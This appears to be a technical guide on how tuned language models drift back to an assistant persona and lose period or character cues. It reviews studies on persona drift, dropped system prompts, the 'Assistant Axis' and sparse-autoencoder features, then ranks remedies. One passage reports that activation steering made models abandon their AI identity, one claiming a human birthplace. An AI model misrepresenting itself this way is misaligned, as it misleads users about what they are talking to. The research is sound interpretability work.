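An average score over a long text can hide a gradual return to the model's default style. The tester should cut each output into equal stretches of, say, 200 words and score them separately. In an invented example, a date judge places a tuned model's first three stretches in 1915, 1938 and 1971, and the base model's in 1914, 1917 and 1921. Without the date cue, the tuned model's output is placed at about 2010 throughout. The tuned model drifts towards its default much faster than the base model drifts from the cued date, so distance from the heading alone can't explain the change.

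Part of this shift may be self-reinforcing, since each modern sentence becomes context for everything that follows. To separate this effect from the heading's fading influence, the tester can replace the first 200 words of output with 200 words from a real 1913 entry, then let the model continue. If the continuation is still modern, the model's earlier modern sentences can't be the cause.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for fictional characters. They had seven tuned models play eight characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full conversation, and asked the same test questions after each cut. They also ran every model through the procedure with no character assigned to measure its default behavior.

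The models' style, knowledge of the character and consistency all declined as the dialogues grew longer. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the default persona, so this wasn't just a general loss of quality. The decline was faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. None of the dialogues exceeded the models' context limits. However, the study didn't test base models, so tuning may not be the cause. The automated judge also agreed only moderately well with a human rater (kappa of 0.65).

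#### Checking that the cue is still in the prompt

Sometimes a model stops following a cue because the software has dropped it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, run on Claude Opus 4.5, that began referring to Paul as someone else. The software had put the persona in the system prompt at the start of the session but left it out of every later request, although the conversation history remained.

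He recreated the fault in sessions where one or more automated check-ins came before a message from the user. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona was in the system prompt every time, but 37 of 40 failed when it was given only at the start. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as another party, didn't recognise that the user was addressing it, or replied with an automated acknowledgement. In 20 sessions where the agent had a conversation with a person instead of a check-in, it never treated Paul as someone else, even when the persona was missing from the system prompt. The conversation history was evidently enough to maintain the persona for at least a short time.

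Normal-looking replies didn't reliably indicate that an agent still identified itself as Paul. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered after the user corrected them, only one still did, compared with all 17 controls. The experiment covers one model in one piece of software, and it doesn't show that a cue wears off while it remains in place. The result is still a good reason for testers to log the full text of every request, especially in a long session.

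### Measuring the persona inside the model

Tests of output can make the persona a likely cause. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a token. *The Assistant Axis* describes a way to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to the assistant:

1. Choose 275 roles, such as a bard, a lawyer or a ghost, and write five system prompts for each.
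2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
3. Have another model pick out the responses that fully adopt the role, with no mention of being an AI.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of those responses, to get one list of numbers per role.
5. Do the same for the default, with no system prompt or one that tells the model to respond as itself.
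6. Subtract the average of the role lists from the default list.

The result, called the Assistant Axis, points from role-playing towards the assistant. A response's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model's activations are. The researchers computed the axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and in each model it was close to the direction along which the roles differed most. Something similar exists before tuning. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants.

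To test whether the direction affects role adoption, the researchers used *steering*, adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as economist and debugger, which the models would usually take on while still identifying as an AI. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to drop that identity. Qwen normally named its developer when asked where it came from, but when steered in the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on non-human identities, while Llama took on human and non-human ones about equally often.

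Steering the model more strongly away from the assistant persona often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role, so such steering doesn't ensure that the model follows its cue. A judge estimating the text's date might mistake this style for period prose.

#### What makes a model drift

The researchers also tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with coding or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next response was to that persona.

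Requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. Technical questions, how-to requests and editing kept them near it. A request for an encyclopedia entry is similar to a technical question, so it may bring out the assistant persona more than a request for a private letter would. Nobody has tested this for documents, and the effect might be hard to notice because encyclopedia prose is already closer to the assistant's default style.

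#### From activity to cause

A tester could record a response's position on the axis under each heading. If modern-sounding entries were also closer to the assistant end, that would fit the override explanation, but something else, such as the subject, could cause both. Steering the model slightly away from the assistant end would give better evidence. If that restored the difference between the 1913 and 2020 headings, the persona would be a more credible cause.

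Maczan took this approach with disclaimers in three of his tuned models. He computed a direction from responses with and without disclaimers, then removed the template and steered the models along that direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the disclaimer rate rose from 52% to 75%, matching its rate with the template. Llama and Qwen also reached or exceeded their template rates. As a control, he kept the template on and steered the models by a random direction of the same size. This had little effect on Llama or Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points, which he can't explain. A test on period prose would need the same control, probably with several random directions.

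*The Assistant Axis* studies roles in conversation, using three open models that do not reason step by step. Its authors doubt that a single straight direction captures the whole persona. No one has yet tested whether a byline or date on a document moves a model along the axis.

### Playing a character and writing one

Asking a model to play an author may preserve more of the assistant persona than asking it to write a text in which someone else speaks. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found evidence for this in *Many Are My Names* (2026) using *sparse autoencoders*. These small networks express a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned set, here about 65,000 per layer. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as childlike speech or teaching.

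The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B three kinds of prompt. In the first, a user with strong feelings wrote to the default assistant. In the second, the system prompt cast the model as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and the user wrote similar messages. In the third, the user asked for a story in which a character expressed an emotion. The prompts produced 42,500 responses of 50 tokens each.

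The researchers recorded which features were active at the boundaries between turns and at the words "I" and "you". They discarded features that were rare, appeared equally in all settings, or depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They then strengthened and weakened each remaining feature and had a language model describe how the output changed. Some features added habits typical of the assistant, such as offering help or reassuring the user. The table gives the average share of responses in which these features were active.

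| Model | Default assistant | Playing a character | Writing a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 82% | 57% | At most 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 56% | At most 0.1% |

(The Llama figures, from a replication, also include features for being an AI.)

A different group of features separated immersed writing from the assistant's detached manner. One was active in 4% of Gemma's ordinary assistant responses, in 45% to 100% of its responses when it played a character, depending on the character, and in every story. It was also active every time Gemma continued a story opening without being asked for a story. Suppressing this feature made the text read like the assistant attempting a story, often with an introductory remark.

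#### What this suggests about framing

A tester can use the 1913 cue in at least three ways: assign the model a role ("You are the editor of an encyclopedia in 1913. Tell me about radium"), request a document ("Write the entry on radium from an encyclopedia of 1913"), or supply the heading and first sentence for the model to continue. The results suggest that assigning a role is the most likely to bring in offers of help and reassurance. They are a good reason to test all three, but they aren't enough to predict which will produce the best period prose.

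One problem is that the assistant and the characters were answering someone who was often upset, while the person asking for a story wasn't. A feature for comforting the user is of little use in a story, whoever is writing it. To check whether this difference mattered, the researchers could have had an upset user ask for a story or a letter.

The study also measured characters who say "I", whereas an encyclopedia entry has only an unnamed narrator. The assistant could still shape a story's narration even if it is absent from the dialogue. The responses were too short to show any return to the default. The assistant-habit group in Gemma had only six features, and their labels depend partly on a language model's interpretation.

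### Choosing a remedy

This table orders the remedies roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | What it requires | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a long assistant prompt with a short request to continue | Control of the system prompt | Genre |
| Repeat the cue in every request | A few more tokens | An assigned persona |
| Remove the chat template | A model that accepts raw text | Self-description and variety |
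| Use the base model to guide the tuned model's output | Both sets of weights | Variety in stories |
| Steer the activations | Access to activations | Assigned roles and disclaimers |
| Fine-tune the tuned model | Suitable texts and computing time | Author, date and stance, in separate studies |
| Start again from a base model, or train one on period text | Much more text and computing time | Date |

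Peeperkorn and colleagues propose *conformative decoding*, which uses predictions from a tuned model's base model to guide the tuned model's choice of each token. This usually made stories more varied without making them worse. The researchers didn't test whether it also brought stories closer to a given author or genre, but it might if the base model follows the cue well.

Steering a model away from the assistant persona adds an unwanted theatrical style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) proposes steering towards an author instead. The method builds directions for several aspects of style from a short sample of the author's writing, then combines them. It needs no training, and the prompt still supplies the content.

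Fine-tuning has the broadest support, but each version solves a different problem. Training on an author's work improved imitation of that author. Training on period texts made GPT-4.1's writing appear to come from almost exactly the right date, but weakened other skills. Recognition-only training restored a model's ability to take either side of a dispute. Spectrum Tuning reversed much of the damage on a mixture of tasks, none of which focused on bylines or dates.

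Fine-tuning may also slow the return to the default. *Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models as speakers in long simulated meetings. Between early and late turns, the accuracy of identifying the intended speaker changed by an average of 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

The crossed test shows which fix in the table to try. If the cue works in plain text but not in the template, removing the template takes far less work than training. If the tuned model doesn't respond to the cue in any format but its base model does, guidance from the base model or further training makes more sense. If neither model has learned how people wrote in 1913, weakening the assistant persona won't help, and the model needs period samples in its context or period text in its training.
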